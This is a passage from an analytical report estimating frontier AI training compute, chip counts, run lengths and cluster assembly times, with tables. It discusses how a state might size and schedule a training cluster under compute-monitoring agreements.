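The peak of 10¹⁵ is roughly that of an H100 calculating with 16-bit numbers. The H100e measure is based on 8-bit numbers, which about double the peak and shorten the run to about ten weeks. If the chips instead use 16-bit numbers and run at 30% of peak, as Epoch AI assumes in one of its examples, the run takes 193 days rather than 145.

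GPT-4's training run provides a rough check on that share. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data indicating that OpenAI used about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has about a third of an H100's speed. If the run took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, the chips would have averaged about 31% of their peak speed.

The 5 × 10²⁶ operations in the example is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which was long the largest known training run. Some newer estimates are higher and some are lower. Bhatia (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at almost 10²⁷ in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, a translated New York Times article. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*.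 The GPUs were Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and 100,000 of them have about the computing power of 250,000 H100s. This fits an earlier estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI, who told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ operations would take at least 200,000 GPUs.

Anthropic appears to need much less. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest models, may be an exception. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had speculated that it took around 10²⁷ (quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos*). A reasonable current range for a frontier model is therefore 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations.

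The table shows the training time across this range, with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and 40% use.

| H100s | 10²⁶ operations | 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 145 days | 723 days | 1,447 days |
| 50,000 | 58 days | 289 days | 579 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 145 days | 289 days |
| 250,000 | 12 days | 58 days | 116 days |

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 20,000 chips 145 days, the same time that 100,000 chips need for the original example. The 20,000 chips would use about 28 megawatts of IT power at the rate estimated for Colossus, a fifth of what xAI needed for its first 100,000. Far more existing buildings could supply that much power, so a state planning a run of this size is more likely to have a hall it can use immediately. But it would need training methods as efficient as Anthropic's, which the company believes are better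 than its competitors'.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the news bad for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, since clusters too small to be monitored might soon be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need. In his example, training Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and newer methods have since cut the requirement threefold. Repeating the training would still take 10²⁶ operations, or a month on 100,000 H100s and ten months on 10,000.

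A state can use fewer chips by training for longer, but only up to a point. Frontier runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI considers runs of more than a year unlikely under current conditions. It attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer runs, so developers have already made much of the possible increase in length. If the run is limited to one year, a state would need at least 8,000 H100s for 10²⁶ operations, 40,000 for 5 × 10²⁶ and 79,000 for 10²⁷. A state might accept a longer run than a company would, particularly if an agreement had slowed its rivals, but other countries would then have more time to find the cluster and stop it.

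Halving the chips in the original example doubles the training time from 145 to 289 days, so training finishes sooner only if the smaller cluster takes at least 145 fewer days to assemble. Halving the cluster would not have saved that much time in Memphis, where xAI had its first 25,000 chips running only 22 days before it had all 100,000.

For a state with an empty hall and plenty of chips, the best cluster size is the one that minimizes the total time for installation and training. Suppose crews install 1,640 chips a day, xAI's average in Memphis, and training starts when the last chip is ready. For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, installation and training would take 320 days with 50,000 chips, 206 with 100,000 and 231 with 300,000. The minimum is 188 days, with about 154,000 chips, split equally between installation and training. Going from 50,000 to 100,000 chips therefore saves almost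 four months, but going on to 154,000 saves less than three more weeks.

A small cluster makes more sense if it lets the state avoid construction. With a hall ready for 50,000 chips, the state could finish the run in 320 days. If it used 100,000 chips and had to build on open land to house them, it would need at least 628 days, even at the pace of Abilene's first building.

### Training before the cluster is complete

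Adding assembly time to training time overstates the total, because training can start on part of a cluster. If some of the chips start early, the run ends sooner by their head start multiplied by their share of the cluster. In Memphis, a quarter of the chips had a 22-day head start, which would shorten a run by five or six days.

The saving is larger when construction is slow. Suppose OpenAI had wanted to complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in Abilene, with every available chip running at the speed and utilization assumed above. The dates below are calculated from Epoch AI's estimates of when each building was ready.

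| When training starts | Chips used | Run ends |
|---|---|---|
| September 26, 2025 | Building 1, joined by Building 2 in December | Early March 2026 |
| December 24, 2025 | Buildings 1 and 2 | Mid-April 2026 |
| November 1, 2026 | All eight buildings | End of November 2026 |

Waiting for the whole campus would shorten the training run to about four weeks, but the model would be ready almost nine months later than if training had started in the first building.

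On March 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was training what he expected to be the best model in the world at Abilene, according to a chronology titled *GPT 6*. OpenAI was doing this with only two of the site's eight buildings in full operation. Those two held about 100,000 chips, which matches Brockman's description of the GPT-6 Astra run, so Altman probably meant that model.

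If crews add chips at a steady pace and each one joins the run immediately, the overlap saves half the installation time. With 100,000 chips installed over 61 days, the total in the original example falls from 206 days to about 175. A real builder would save less. To add chips, engineers have to pause the run, reload the latest saved weights and divide the work again, so they would probably add a whole hall at a time. Each new hall also needs a fast connection to the chips already in use.

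Even if the main run waits for the full cluster, engineers can use the first chips to test the network and software and try the training program on smaller models, as xAI may have done in July 2024. A state would need similar tests, and it could do most of them while crews were installing racks.
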